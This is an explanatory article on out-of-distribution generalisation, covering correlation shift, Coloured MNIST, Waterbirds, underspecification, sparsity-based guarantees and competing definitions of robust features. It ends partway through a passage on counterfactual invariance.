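# Out-of-distribution generalisation: which features a model should rely on when correlations change between training and test

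## What does it mean for a model to rely on a feature when the data change?

Out-of-distribution generalisation is a machine-learning model's ability to stay accurate on data that differ systematically from its training data. An image classifier, for instance, learns from labelled examples drawn from a probability distribution over pairs (x, y), where x is the input and y its label. This is the training distribution. The test distribution produces the inputs the model receives after training. Standard learning theory assumes that the two distributions are identical and that every example is drawn independently (the "i.i.d." assumption, for independent and identically distributed). Test data from the training distribution are called in-distribution (ID), and test data from a different distribution are called out-of-distribution (OOD).

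*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky et al., 2019) gives the example of a network trained to distinguish cows from camels. Most photographs of cows show green pasture and most photographs of camels show desert, so the network can do well in training by classifying green landscapes as cows and beige ones as camels. It then fails on a cow on a beach. A feature is any property of the input that a model can use to predict the label. The animal's shape is a core feature, meaning that it belongs to the task as its designer intends it. The landscape is a spurious feature, because it predicts the label in training but its relation to the label changes in the test distributions that matter.

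The ordinary way to train a model is empirical risk minimisation (ERM). A loss function ℓ gives each prediction a number for how wrong it is, and training looks for the parameters θ with the lowest average loss over the n training examples:

θ_ERM = argmin over θ of (1/n) Σ ℓ(θ; x, y)

This average error does not distinguish an animal from its background. The model learns to use features that lower the error, regardless of why they lower it.

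Training data often come from several sources, such as different hospitals or camera sites. A source with its own distribution is called an environment, or domain. Developers often discard information about the source. Arjovsky and colleagues point out that the handwritten digits in MNIST, a widely used image dataset, came from different writers under different conditions, and that its makers shuffled them so that the training and test sets would contain similar mixes of writers. Shuffling makes the test easier and hides which relations hold across writers. A group is a finer division of the data, made up of examples that share one label and one value of the spurious feature, such as images of cows on sand.

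### How the data can change

In *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012) define dataset shift as any difference between the training and test distributions of (x, y). They also criticise the field's terminology, having found published definitions of "covariate shift" that contradict one another. Three names for types of shift have since become fairly standard, and the survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) still uses them to classify shifts.

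Under covariate shift, how often each input occurs changes, but the probability of each label given the input, p(y | x), stays the same. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and then used at night. Brightness and contrast differ, but an image of a pedestrian still has the label "pedestrian".

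Under label shift, the label frequencies change, but the distribution of inputs given each label, p(x | y), stays the same. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, imagine a pneumonia predictor trained in August, when 0.1% of patients have the disease. In January the same model flags 5% of patients. Pneumonia has become more common, but it looks the same on an X-ray. The higher frequency also changes p(y | x), since a cough is stronger evidence of pneumonia during an epidemic.

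Concept shift is a change in p(y | x) while the inputs stay the same. If a hospital changed its criteria for diagnosing pneumonia, identical X-rays would receive different labels.

Correlation shift concerns one feature at a time. Li, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization*, describe it with the cows and camels again: what counts as a cow stays fixed, and what changes is how often cows stand on grass. Ye, Li and colleagues (2021), in *OoD-Bench*, put this formally. They assume that some features determine the label, and do so in the same way in training and at test. The remaining features can go wrong in two ways. A feature value that occurs in only one of the two distributions produces what they call diversity shift, as when the test set holds drawings and the training set held only photographs. A feature value z that occurs in both distributions,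 but with different label probabilities, produces correlation shift. For a feature with discrete values its size is

D_cor = ½ Σ_z √(p(z) q(z)) Σ_y |p(y | z) − q(y | z)|

where p is the training distribution and q the test distribution. The measure runs from 0 to 1, and the square root keeps values that are rare in either distribution from counting for much. Correlation shift is the main subject of everything that follows, because it is the kind of change that turns a helpful feature into a harmful one.

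### Coloured MNIST

Arjovsky and colleagues built this dataset to test invariant risk minimisation, a training method that looks for relations that hold in every environment. They started from MNIST's grey images and provisionally labelled the digits 0 to 4 as 0 and the digits 5 to 9 as 1. They then flipped each label with probability 0.25. The digit's shape therefore agrees with the final label 75% of the time, so no model that uses shape alone can exceed 75% accuracy on new images.

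Colour was added last, with red for label 1 and green for label 0, but with deliberate errors at a rate that depends on the environment. The error rate is 0.2 in one training environment and 0.1 in the other, so colour agrees with the label 80% and 90% of the time. In the test environment the error rate is 0.9, so colour agrees only 10% of the time. Later papers, including Li and colleagues', write these environments as +80%, +90% and −90%. By the measure above, the correlation shift for colour is 0.1 between the two training environments and 0.8 between the 90% environment and the test environment. The training data therefore contain a hint that colour is unstable, but the shift within them is much smaller than the shift at test.

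Arjovsky and colleagues trained a network by ERM on the two training environments together. It scored 87.4% on those environments and 17.1% at test, where random guessing would score 50%. Following colour alone would give 85% on the pooled training environments, and no rule can do better on new images from those environments, so the other 2.4 points presumably come from memorised training examples. The same kind of network scored 73.0% at test when trained on grey images, which had no colour to exploit.

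The dataset also shows that correlation shift fits the older categories poorly. Take a red 7, where shape and colour both point to label 1. If the two labels are equally common, that label is right with probability 0.96 in the 90% environment and 0.25 at test, so p(y | x) changes. The mix of images changes too, since shape and colour agree in 70% of images in the 90% environment and 30% at test. Moreno-Torres and colleagues thought that problems where the input determines the label were impossible to solve if both changed at once. Coloured MNIST is solvable in principle only because the relation between shape and label stays the same.

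### Waterbirds

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) made a more natural-looking example in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto backgrounds of water (ocean or lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). The task is to tell waterbirds (seabirds and waterfowl, such as gulls, pelicans and mallards) from landbirds (all other birds). In the 4,795 training images, 95% of waterbirds appear on water and 95% of landbirds on land, according to the counts in *ExMap* (2024).

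| Group | Training images | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 73.0% |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 3.8% |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 1.2% |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 22.0% |

In the Waterbirds test set, each type of bird appears equally often on both backgrounds, so the background stops being informative. In Coloured MNIST, by contrast, the correlation between colour and label reverses at test. Sagawa and colleagues added no noise to the Waterbirds labels, so a model that recognised every bird would always be right. The core feature is therefore the better predictor even in training, whereas the spurious feature is the better predictor in the Coloured MNIST training data. According to *Transfer Learning under Group-Label Shift* (2025), Waterbirds probably shows both covariate shift and label shift, since the proportion of waterbirds also differs between training and test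 data.

A model that looked only at the background would be right on 95% of the training images and wrong on every image in the two small groups. Average accuracy hides this failure, so Sagawa and colleagues also report worst-group accuracy, which is the lowest of the accuracies computed separately for the four groups. Their ERM model, a standard image network called ResNet50, had an average accuracy of 97.3% on test images but only 60.0% in its worst group.

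Average accuracy can be much higher than worst-group accuracy because Sagawa and colleagues weight each group's test accuracy by its share of the training set. The average therefore describes performance on the training distribution, and a model could misclassify every waterbird on land and lose only 1.2 points. If the test distribution mixes the same four groups in other proportions, accuracy on it is a weighted average of the four group accuracies, so it cannot fall below the lowest of them. The worst-group accuracy of 60% is thus a lower bound for every possible mix, although it is estimated from a limited number of images. This bound does not apply to birds on a background that belongs to none of the groups, such as a city street.

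### Measuring reliance

A low worst-group score suggests that a model uses the background, but small groups are also hard to learn for other reasons. A more direct test is to change the feature and see whether the model's predictions change.

One way to measure how much a model relies on a feature, such as colour, is to shuffle that feature across the data. Each image gets the colour of another image chosen at random, and everything else stays the same. Each colour is then as common as before but carries no information about the label. *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (Fisher, Rudin and Dominici, 2018) defines a model's reliance on a feature as its expected loss after such a shuffle divided by its expected loss before. A ratio of 1 means no reliance, and a ratio of 2 means that shuffling the feature doubles the loss.

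In Coloured MNIST, with the error rate as the loss, shuffling colour raises the error of the rule "red means 1, green means 0" from 10% to 50% in the 90% environment, a ratio of 5. In the 80% environment the ratio is 2.5. At test the rule starts with an error of 90%, so shuffling lowers the error to 50%, and the ratio is about 0.56. Fisher and colleagues mention that a ratio below 1 can arise when a model treats a negative correlation as positive. The rule is the same in all three environments, and shuffling changes half of its predictions in each. The share of predictions that change shows whether the model uses the feature, while the change in loss also depends on whether using it helps in that distribution.

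Shuffling can also show that a model ignores a predictive feature it could have learned to use. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) describes networks trained on images that join an MNIST digit to a CIFAR-10 photograph, with either half enough to predict the label almost perfectly. Shuffling the digits reduced the networks' accuracy to chance, while shuffling the photographs had no effect, even though a network trained on the photographs alone reached 95.4%.

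The other way is to test the model on inputs where the features indicate different labels, such as a green 7 or a gull in a forest. The feature that decides the prediction is the dominant feature. In the best-known experiment of this kind, Geirhos and colleagues used images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as an aeroplane with the texture of a clock. Convolutional networks (the standard image networks of the time) tended to classify these images by texture, while people tended to go by shape. Many researchers concluded that such networks rely on texture.

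Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) dispute that inference in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*. They argue that a feature may win a conflict only because it is more conspicuous. In the conflict images, the texture covered the background as well as the object, which gave it an advantage, and it also included colour and bits of outline. They instead removed one feature at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. An ordinary ResNet50 kept 80% of its original accuracy when a filter smoothed away texture, but only 28% when they cut the image into small patches and rearranged them, which destroys local shape.

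This is a fair objection to reading too much into conflict tests, but the removal results also need careful interpretation. In Burgert and colleagues' own checks, the smoothing filter left about half of the measured texture in place, whereas rearranging the patches left less than a fifth of the shape, so the two features were not removed equally. Scrambled images also look unlike anything in the training set, and some of the lost accuracy may reflect this unfamiliarity rather than the missing shape. Conflict tests and removal tests answer related but different questions, so a claim that a model "relies on" a feature is clear only if it specifies the test used.

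None of these tests can establish which features a model *should* rely on. In Coloured MNIST, shape and colour both predict the label in both training environments, and colour predicts it better. In Waterbirds, the background alone predicts the label correctly for 95% of training images. Since both features predict the label in training, we need some other reason to prefer one of them.

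## Can the training data alone show which features to rely on?

Suppose that in every training image the digits 5 to 9 are red and labelled 1, while the digits 0 to 4 are green and labelled 0. The rules "red means 1" and "5 or higher means 1" then give the same answer on every training image and every held-out image from the same source, so more data of this kind cannot show which rule to rely on. Choosing between them would require the label of an image on which they disagree, such as a green 7, and the training data contains no such image.

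The philosopher Nelson Goodman published a puzzle of this form in 1946. For some future time t, an object is "grue" if it is green and observed before t, or blue and not observed before t. Every emerald observed so far is both green and grue. "All emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" therefore fit the evidence equally well, but they predict different colours for emeralds first observed after t. Goodman argued that we can't reject "grue" just because its definition mentions a time, since whether a definition has to do so depends on which words the language treats as basic. Suppose an object is "bleen" if it is blue and observed before t, or green and not observed before t. Someone whose basic words were "grue" and "bleen" would have to mention t to define "green".

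*Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Aaronson, Lee and Li, 2026) gives a machine-learning version of the grue problem. A classifier learns to recognise cats from photographs in which one particular pixel always has the same colour. It may have learned the rule "cat" or the rule "cat XOR pixel colour", where XOR ("exclusive or") is true when exactly one of two conditions holds. The two rules give the same answers as long as the pixel keeps its training colour. If the colour changes, the second rule labels every cat a non-cat and everything else a cat. In the grue problem, "first observed after t" plays the role of the pixel.

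### Why more data from the same source may not help

Two rules need not agree exactly for this problem to arise. Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?*, consider two numerical functions whose typical (root-mean-square) difference over the training range is at most ε, and add noise with standard deviation σ to the observations. They prove that any procedure for deciding from n examples which function produced the data will, for at least one of the two, be right with probability at most

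Φ(√n · ε / 2σ)

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. If ε is 1% of σ, a hundred examples allow at most 52%, while a million examples all but remove the limit. If ε is zero, the limit is 50% for any n. Cross-validation and held-out test sets from the training range fall under the same limit.

In one simple experiment, researchers trained neural networks to predict sin(x) for x between −π and π, where a polynomial of degree 9 is almost identical to it. A network that received x as its input had an error of 0.3% in that range and 155.9% between π and 3π. The same kind of network, given sin(x) and cos(x) as inputs, had an error of 0.3% in both ranges. The data had no noise, so in principle they distinguished the sine from the polynomial, but outside the training range the first network followed neither. The networks performed differently there because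 the researchers gave them different inputs, and their errors inside the training range did not reveal this difference.

Even when features often disagree in training, it can be just as hard to tell which one to rely on. In *ZIN*, Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022) built a counterpart to Coloured MNIST called MCOLOR, in which colour agrees with the label 85% of the time in both training environments, while shape agrees 80% of the time in one and 70% in the other. If each dataset's two environments are pooled in equal parts, the joint distribution of shape, colour and label is identical in both datasets. For example, shape and colour both match the label in 63.75% of images in each pool. But the stable feature is shape in Coloured MNIST and colour in MCOLOR, so no method that receives only the pooled images and labels can identify it correctly in both.

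Lin and colleagues tested this with a test environment in which the unstable feature agrees with the label only 10% of the time. The methods they compared included EIIL, which infers the environments from the errors of an ordinary model; LfF, which gives more weight to examples that a deliberately biased model gets wrong; and invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which they gave the true environment labels.

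| Method | Environment labels | Test accuracy, Coloured MNIST | Test accuracy, MCOLOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | No | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| LfF | No | 21.2% | 74.2% |
| EIIL | No | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| IRM | Yes | 66.4% | 84.7% |

EIIL succeeded on Coloured MNIST because it assumes that the feature an ordinary model prefers is the spurious one, but this assumption is false in MCOLOR. Lin and colleagues also prove that, for any distribution of inputs and labels that their kind of causal model can produce, a different causal model with different stable features produces the same distribution.

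### What the impossibility theorems require

A developer often has test inputs without labels, such as scans from a new hospital. In domain adaptation, the learner receives labelled examples from the training distribution p and unlabelled examples from the test distribution q. In *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010) examined three assumptions that might make these examples enough to learn to predict well on q.

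The first is covariate shift, under which each input keeps its label probabilities. The second is that the inputs have similar distributions, as measured by

d = 2 · max over A of |p(A) − q(A)|

where A ranges over the sets of inputs on which some two rules in the learner's class disagree. The third is that some single rule h in the class does well on both distributions, so that

λ = min over h of [err_p(h) + err_q(h)]

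is small. Earlier work had shown that a rule's test error exceeds its training error by at most λ + d, so the second and third assumptions together are sufficient. The 2010 theorems show that neither can be dropped, even if covariate shift holds. Without one of them, there are distributions for which every learner, with any number of examples, faces some labelling on which its test error is at least 50% with probability at least one half.

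In the proof, the training inputs lie at the odd multiples of a tiny step on a line and the test inputs at the even multiples. The learner chooses among thresholds, which assign 1 to everything below some point and 0 to the rest. The two sets are so finely interleaved that d is close to zero. Every training point is labelled 0. Since no test point occurs in training, covariate shift holds however the test points are labelled. The test points could all be labelled 1 or all be labelled 0. The learner receives the same data in both cases, and its error rates in the two cases add up to 100%, so in one of them it is wrong at least half the time.

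A similar construction shows that a popular remedy, giving more weight to training examples that resemble the test inputs, can fail. Ben-David and colleagues describe two tasks that look the same in training. Reweighting reduces the test error from 100% to zero in one task but raises it from zero to 100% in the other.

These are worst-case results, and Ben-David and colleagues say that domain adaptation clearly works in practice. The theorems rule out a guarantee that makes no assumption about how test labels relate to training labels. One such assumption is that λ is small, but unlabelled test data cannot confirm it. A small λ is also not enough for the red and green digits. If shape determines the label everywhere, λ is zero. But shape and colour never disagree in training, so if they disagree on half of the test images, d is at least 1 and the bound allows any error.

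### Underspecification

In practice, chance can decide which of several equally good rules a model learns. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, called a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models with about the same in-distribution accuracy. Such models may behave very differently on other data. The paper contrasted underspecification with structural failures, in which the best in-distribution model has to use the spurious feature. Failure on Coloured MNIST is structural because colour predicts the training labels better than shape does. The perfectly coloured digits are a case of underspecification.

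One of their examples is a standard epidemic model. Early in an outbreak, infections grow at the rate β − 1/D, where β is the transmission rate and D is how long a person stays infectious. Early case counts can therefore show this difference, but not β and D separately. A disease with β = 0.3 and D = 10 days and one with β = 0.7 and D = 2 days both start out growing at 0.2 per day. In the model, though, the first peaks with about 30% of the population infected at once and the second with about 5%.

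D'Amour and colleagues also trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 that differed only in the random seed. Their accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated versions, it averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. The spread was much smaller for some other changes, such as brightness (0.3 points). Fine-tuned versions of the language model BERT showed a similar pattern. Their scores on a sentence-similarity task ranged from 0.87 to 0.90, but the correlation between their gender associations for occupations and US employment figures ranged from 0.3 to 0.7.

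Validation scores on data from the training source can still fail to show which model will do best elsewhere. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) fine-tuned a two-billion-parameter speech-recognition model six times from identical starting weights. The six versions' word error rates differed by at most 0.04 points on held-out recordings from the training source, but by up to 8.57 points on Common Voice, a collection of recordings from many different speakers. Choosing the version with the best in-domain validation score would have selected the one that did worst on Common Voice.

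### Sparse rules

If several rules fit the data, a learner needs some way to choose among them. Aaronson and colleagues propose a form of Occam's razor that favours sparse rules, meaning those that depend on few features. Let an input consist of n features x₁, …, xₙ, and let Feat(h) be the set of features that can change the answer of a rule h. The rule is k-sparse if Feat(h) has at most k members.

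Their basic theorem assumes that a k-sparse true rule f gives every example its label, without noise. The learner sees m training examples and may choose any k-sparse rule h in its class that labels all of them correctly. With probability at least 1 − δ, every such rule is wrong on at most a fraction ε of test inputs, provided that two conditions hold. There must be enough examples:

m ≥ C · (VCdim(H_k) + k log n) / ε · log(1/(δε))

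The set A = Feat(h) ∪ Feat(f) contains every feature that the learned rule h or the true rule f uses. These features must have the same joint distribution in training and at test. All other features may change in any way.

In the formula, C is a constant, and H_k is the class of rules available once the k features are fixed. Its VC dimension, a measure of flexibility, is the largest number of points to which those rules can assign every possible combination of labels. The term k log n accounts for not knowing in advance which features matter. It grows slowly with n, so going from a thousand features to a million only doubles it.

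Classical learning theory shows that, with enough examples, every rule h that fits them all disagrees with f on at most a fraction ε of the training distribution. The proof adds one step. Whether h and f disagree on an input depends only on the features in A, so if those features have the same joint distribution at test, h and f disagree at the same rate there.

A rule that fits the training data can fail on the test data even when the true rule's features have the same distribution in both. Aaronson and colleagues give an example with the same form as the cat and the pixel. Let the true rule be f(x) = x₁, and let x₂ be 0 throughout training. The rule h(x) = x₁ XOR x₂ then labels every training example correctly. If x₂ is 1 throughout the test data, h is always wrong, even though the distribution of x₁ has not changed. The theorem's condition excludes this case because h uses x₂, and x₂ has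 changed. A learner that takes the sparsest rule that fits would choose x₁ alone and avoid the mistake.

A second version of the theorem requires only partial overlap. Any event involving the features in A that has probability at least ε at test must be at least r times as probable in training as at test. The learner then needs more examples, because rε replaces ε in the formula. Suppose that colour and shape conflict in 5% of training images and 50% of test images, and that each kind of conflict is equally common. Then r is 0.1, and the learner needs somewhat more than ten times as many examples. The number of examples needed grows without limit as the conflicts become rarer in training.

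A feature such as shape depends on many pixels, so a rule that uses it is not sparse in the raw input. Aaronson and colleagues therefore extend the result to rules they call subspace juntas, which have the form f(x) = g(Wx), where the matrix W reduces the n input values to k weighted sums. The learned and true rules together use at most 2k directions in the input space, and the joint distributions along those directions must match, or sufficiently overlap, between training and test.

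The extension needs a limit on g. Even a fixed square wave, applied to an arbitrary weighted sum, can produce every combination of labels on arbitrarily large sets of points, so no finite number of examples would be enough. The VC dimension stays finite for rules built from a fixed number of polynomial inequalities of limited degree, which include classifiers based on ReLU networks (a common type of neural network). However, it grows in proportion to n, whereas in the sparse version it grows only with log n.

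This frees the theory from treating individual pixels as the basic features, but Goodman's point about language still applies. If the inputs were "grue" and "observed after t", each coded as 0 or 1, then "green" would be the XOR of the two and "grue" would be the sparser rule. Counting directions instead of features only produces a tie, because the XOR is true exactly when the two inputs add up to 1 and so also depends on a single weighted sum. The same tie arises between x₁ and x₁ XOR x₂ in the earlier example. The approach relies on the world already being presented in suitable features, which Aaronson and colleagues state as one of its three main ingredients.

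Aaronson and colleagues also tried sparsity on US census data, training models in California to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 and testing them in Texas. A penalty on the weights controlled how many of 711 input columns a model used. Accuracy in Texas, averaged over the two classes, peaked at 86.8% with about 102 columns and fell to 85.4% with about 604. On held-out Californian data, models that used more columns did slightly better, at 87.7% against 87.5%, so a developer with only Californian data would not have chosen the best model for Texas. The effect is small, and they call it an association. They measured how much each column's distribution changed separately, whereas the theorem concerns joint distributions, and nobody knows which features the true rule uses.

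### Sparsity cannot choose between colour and shape

In the digits example, colour and shape always agree in training. If we treat them as two features, "red means 1" uses only colour and "5 or higher means 1" uses only shape, so both rules are 1-sparse. Both also fit every training example, however many there are. Sparsity favours shape over "shape XOR pixel", but it doesn't favour shape over colour.

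If shape is the true rule and the learner picks colour, A contains both features, so the theorem requires their joint distribution to stay the same. A test set with green 7s and red 2s breaks this condition, even if the proportions of red and green and of high and low digits are unchanged. The version with partial overlap does not help either, because conflicts have probability zero in training, which makes r zero. The theorem is correct, but it does not cover the change that makes a spurious feature harmful.

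With real images, sparsity may even favour the wrong rule. A single weighted sum, total red minus total green, identifies a digit's colour, but recognising its shape takes more than one, so a learner that selects the smallest subspace would use colour. Trained neural networks similarly often rely on whichever features are easiest to learn.

Noisy labels weaken the guarantee further. Aaronson and colleagues bound the test error in this case by (opt + λ)/r + ε, where opt is the lowest training error in the class and λ is the same quantity as in the impossibility theorems. For single-feature rules on Coloured MNIST, colour gives opt = 0.15 and shape gives λ = 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. Shape and colour conflict in 32.5% of the pooled training images and 70% of the test images, so r is about 0.46. The bound is then 1.4, which guarantees nothing because an error rate cannot exceed 1.

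### What other information can decide

Data from several environments can distinguish a stable relation from an unstable one, as IRM's results on both of Lin and colleagues' datasets illustrate. The environments have to differ in the right ways. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) analyses a linear model with d input dimensions, of which k are stable, and finds that the stable part is generally identifiable when the environments vary in d − k independent directions. *Causal Learning with the Invariance Principle* (2026) shows that two additional environments are enough under other assumptions, including that every source of noise in a causal model shifts in at least two environments. If the environment labels are missing, a record of when or where each example was collected can sometimes replace them.

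Knowing how the data arose can also show which features to rely on. D'Amour and colleagues discuss a skin-cancer classifier that relied on surgical ink, which doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The ink predicts cancer well in the training images, but it records a doctor's earlier judgement. Someone who knows this can foresee that the ink will be missing when the classifier is supposed to help make that judgement.

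A third option is a prior over rules, meaning a preference that the learner has before seeing any data. Sparsity is one example. *Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum* (2023) analyses another, a preference for low-degree polynomials. If we write the two values of each feature as +1 and −1, XOR becomes a product and has degree 2, so this prior also rejects "x₁ XOR x₂" when x₂ is constant in training. It doesn't favour colour or shape over the other, because both are single features and have degree 1. A prior helps only if it ranks the intended rule first, and the training data cannot show whether it does.

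A developer could learn from unlabelled test images that green 7s exist, and therefore that the choice between colour and shape matters, but not what label a green 7 should have. Unlabelled test images can be more useful under further assumptions. Ben-David and Urner, in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, describe settings in which a large unlabelled test sample provably reduces the number of labelled training examples a learner needs.

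The most direct way to learn which feature to rely on is to ask a person who knows the intended task. If labels are free of noise and colour and shape are the only candidate features, that person needs to label only one green 7. Labelling another thousand images from the training source would not help, because none of them would be a green 7. Someone has to find or create an image on which the candidate rules disagree, so they first need to know what those rules are.

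## What makes a feature robust?

Labels, extra environments and expert advice can all help a developer choose between features, but the developer still has to decide what kind of feature to look for. In *A Causal Framework to Unify Common Domain Generalization Approaches*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) list eight names used in the literature: content, semantic, core, causal, intended, stable, domain-independent and invariant. They treat all eight as descriptions of the same thing, which works in the model they assume. In that model, two hidden sets of factors produce each image. The core factors alone determine the label, in the same way in every environment. The other factors, such as background and pose, affect only the image, and their correlation with the core factors changes between environments. A cow's shape therefore causes its label, has a stable relation to it, and is what a person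 would look at to assign it. In problems that don't fit this model, these descriptions can apply to different features.

### Six definitions

The most common definition asks for a stable relation to the label. A set of features S is invariant if

P_e(Y | X_S) = P_e′(Y | X_S) for all environments e and e′

where Y is the label and X_S are the values of the features in S. Shape meets this condition in Coloured MNIST, and colour does not. Rojas-Carulla, Schölkopf and colleagues (2015), in *Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning*, point out that a developer can test the equality across the training environments, but has to assume that it also holds at test.

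Other researchers look for the direct causes of the label. A structural causal model gives each variable an equation, such as

Y ← f(X_pa, noise)

where the arrow means that changing the right-hand side changes Y, but changing Y leaves the right-hand side alone. The variables X_pa are the label's direct causes, or parents. Sun exposure is a cause of skin cancer, whereas a changed mole is one of its effects.

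Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, define a property of predictions instead of features. Let Z be something that should not matter, such as a film's genre when a model predicts star ratings from the text of reviews. X(z) is the review that would have existed if the genre had been z and everything else had stayed the same. Counterfactual invariance to Z means that a predictor f gives all these versions of a review the same rating:

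f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all z and z′

Replacing the name of a comedy actor with that of a romantic lead should then leave the predicted rating unchanged.

A more general definition starts from accuracy. The developer chooses a set 𝒬 of distributions in which the model may have to work, and looks for the predictor whose worst expected loss over that set is lowest:

f* = argmin over f of max over Q in 𝒬 of E_Q[ℓ(f(X), Y)]

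The robust features are the ones f* uses. For Waterbirds, if 𝒬 contains every mixture of the four groups, f* is the model with the lowest worst-group loss.

"Robust" means something else again in research on adversarial examples, which are inputs with changes too small for people to notice that nevertheless make a model fail. Ilyas and colleagues proposed in 2019 that models rely partly on patterns that predict the label on ordinary inputs but do not survive such changes, as Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, summarises the idea. If labels are −1 or +1 and the feature is a number g(x), a feature is useful when y · g(x) is positive on average. It is robust in this sense if the average stays positive after an adversary has chosen the worst small change δ for every input:

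E[min over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of y · g(x + δ)] > 0

A feature's robustness depends a great deal on the strength of its signal. Elimadi gave a small network inputs with 30 strong features and 70 that were 30 times weaker, and trained it partly on adversarially changed inputs. The network discarded the 70 weak features and no others. It only had to reconstruct its input, so this result is not evidence about whether a feature's relation to a label is stable.

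Under the last definition, a feature is robust if the designer intended the model to use it. Zhang and colleagues come close to formalising this when they describe an image's core factors as the information a person relies on to label it. A model should give the same prediction for any two images that share their core factors, such as one gull over the sea and the same gull in a forest. They prove that a model that does this and has the lowest possible training loss is optimal in every test environment whose core factors all occur in training.

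Two datasets already described show that some of these definitions classify the same feature differently. The background in Waterbirds is robust to small perturbations, because no invisible change to the pixels turns an ocean into a forest, but it is spurious by the other definitions. In Lin and colleagues' MCOLOR, colour has the stable relation to the label, but a designer who wanted a digit reader would still want the model to use shape.

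### Symptoms can predict better than causes

Doctors diagnose diseases largely from symptoms, which are effects of the disease. A simple case of a model that Rojas-Carulla and colleagues analyse shows why a robust predictor may need them. Let X be a risk factor, Y the severity of a disease and Z a symptom:

Y = X + ε
Z = cY + η

Suppose a risk factor X causes a disease Y, which produces a symptom Z, with Y = X + ε and Z = cY + η. X, ε and η are independent normal variables with mean 0 and variance 1, and c is how strongly the disease produces the symptom. The best prediction of Y from the cause alone is X, with an expected squared error of 1. If c = 1, the best prediction from both features is (X + Z)/2, and the error falls to 0.5. As long as c stays at 1, P(Y | X, Z) is the same in every population, even if the distribution of the risk factor changes. The cause and the symptom together are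 therefore an invariant set, and they predict the disease more accurately than the cause alone.

The symptom alone is not invariant. If the variance of the risk factor rises from 1 to 4, the best prediction from the symptom alone changes from 2Z/3 to 5Z/6, but the best prediction from both features is still (X + Z)/2. Testing features one at a time can therefore wrongly rule out a set that has a stable relation to the label.

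Suppose now that a model learns (X + Z)/2 where c = 1, and that c then changes. Its error becomes

0.5c² − 1.5c + 1.5

The error is 1.5 if the symptom is no longer related to the disease (c = 0) and 3.5 if the relation reverses (c = −1), so in both cases the cause alone would have been better. But the error stays below 1 for every c between about 0.38 and 2.62, so the symptom improves predictions there even though its relation to the disease is not stable in the strict sense.

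*How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example with two causes and two symptoms of skin cancer. Two patient populations differ in skin tone, which affects one of the symptoms, and nobody knows whether the other symptom differs as well. If it does, only the two causes form an invariant set; otherwise, a model should use that symptom too.

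A few labelled patients from the new population may be enough to decide which features to use. For linear regression, Kostin and colleagues prove that the number needed is roughly proportional to log(m)/Δ, where m is the number of candidate feature sets and Δ is the gap in test error between the best set and the others. The result assumes plenty of training data and limits on how much the inputs shift. No method can reliably pick the better of two candidates with many fewer patients. Large shifts tend to make Δ large, so causal knowledge is most useful and easiest to apply when populations differ a lot.

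### Necessary but not sufficient

In language tasks, a feature can mislead a model and still be part of the correct reasoning. In natural language inference, for example, a model judges whether a second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. In MNLI, a large dataset for this task, second sentences that contain a negation word are much more likely to be contradictions. A model may therefore learn to answer "contradiction" whenever it finds "not".

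Joshi, Pan and He (2022) distinguish features that are necessary but not sufficient for a label from features that are irrelevant to it. *Overcoming Spurious Correlations in NLP* (He, 2022) explains the distinction with short examples. "I don't love dogs" contradicts "I love dogs", but "I don't love cats" does not, so negation is not sufficient for a contradiction. It is still necessary in the first pair, which would not be a contradiction without it, so a model has to take negation into account. The film title "Titanic" may go with positive reviews because famous films tend to get good ones, but replacing it with another title should not change the predicted sentiment. The title is therefore irrelevant, and a model should ignore it.

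The distinction also affects what a developer can expect from balanced data. He and her co-authors trained a language model on MNLI examples chosen so that high word overlap between the two sentences no longer predicted the label. The model still did worse on sentence pairs with low overlap. According to He, the words that decide the label are different when overlap is low, so the model encounters patterns it has rarely or never seen. When a feature is irrelevant to the task, like the exclamation marks the researchers added to some examples, breaking its correlation with the label does let a model learn the core features.

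Veitch and colleagues also experimented with MNLI, and they required predictions to be invariant to the presence of negation words. This is consistent with negation changing a sentence's meaning, because of the counterfactual they had in mind. MNLI's annotators received a label and wrote a sentence to fit it, so the label is a cause of the text. Changing only the author's decision to use negation would still produce a contradiction, but in different words, perhaps "I hate dogs" instead of "I don't love dogs". Counterfactual invariance requires the same prediction for those two sentences, but not for "I love dogs" and "I don't love dogs", which have different labels.

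Nobody observes both versions of a text, so Veitch and colleagues worked out what counterfactual invariance implies for ordinary data. The answer depends on the direction of cause and effect:

- If the label causes the text, as in MNLI, the predictions must be independent of Z among examples with the same label.
- If the text causes the label, as when readers vote on whether a review is helpful, and a hidden common cause links Z to the label, the predictions must be independent of Z overall.

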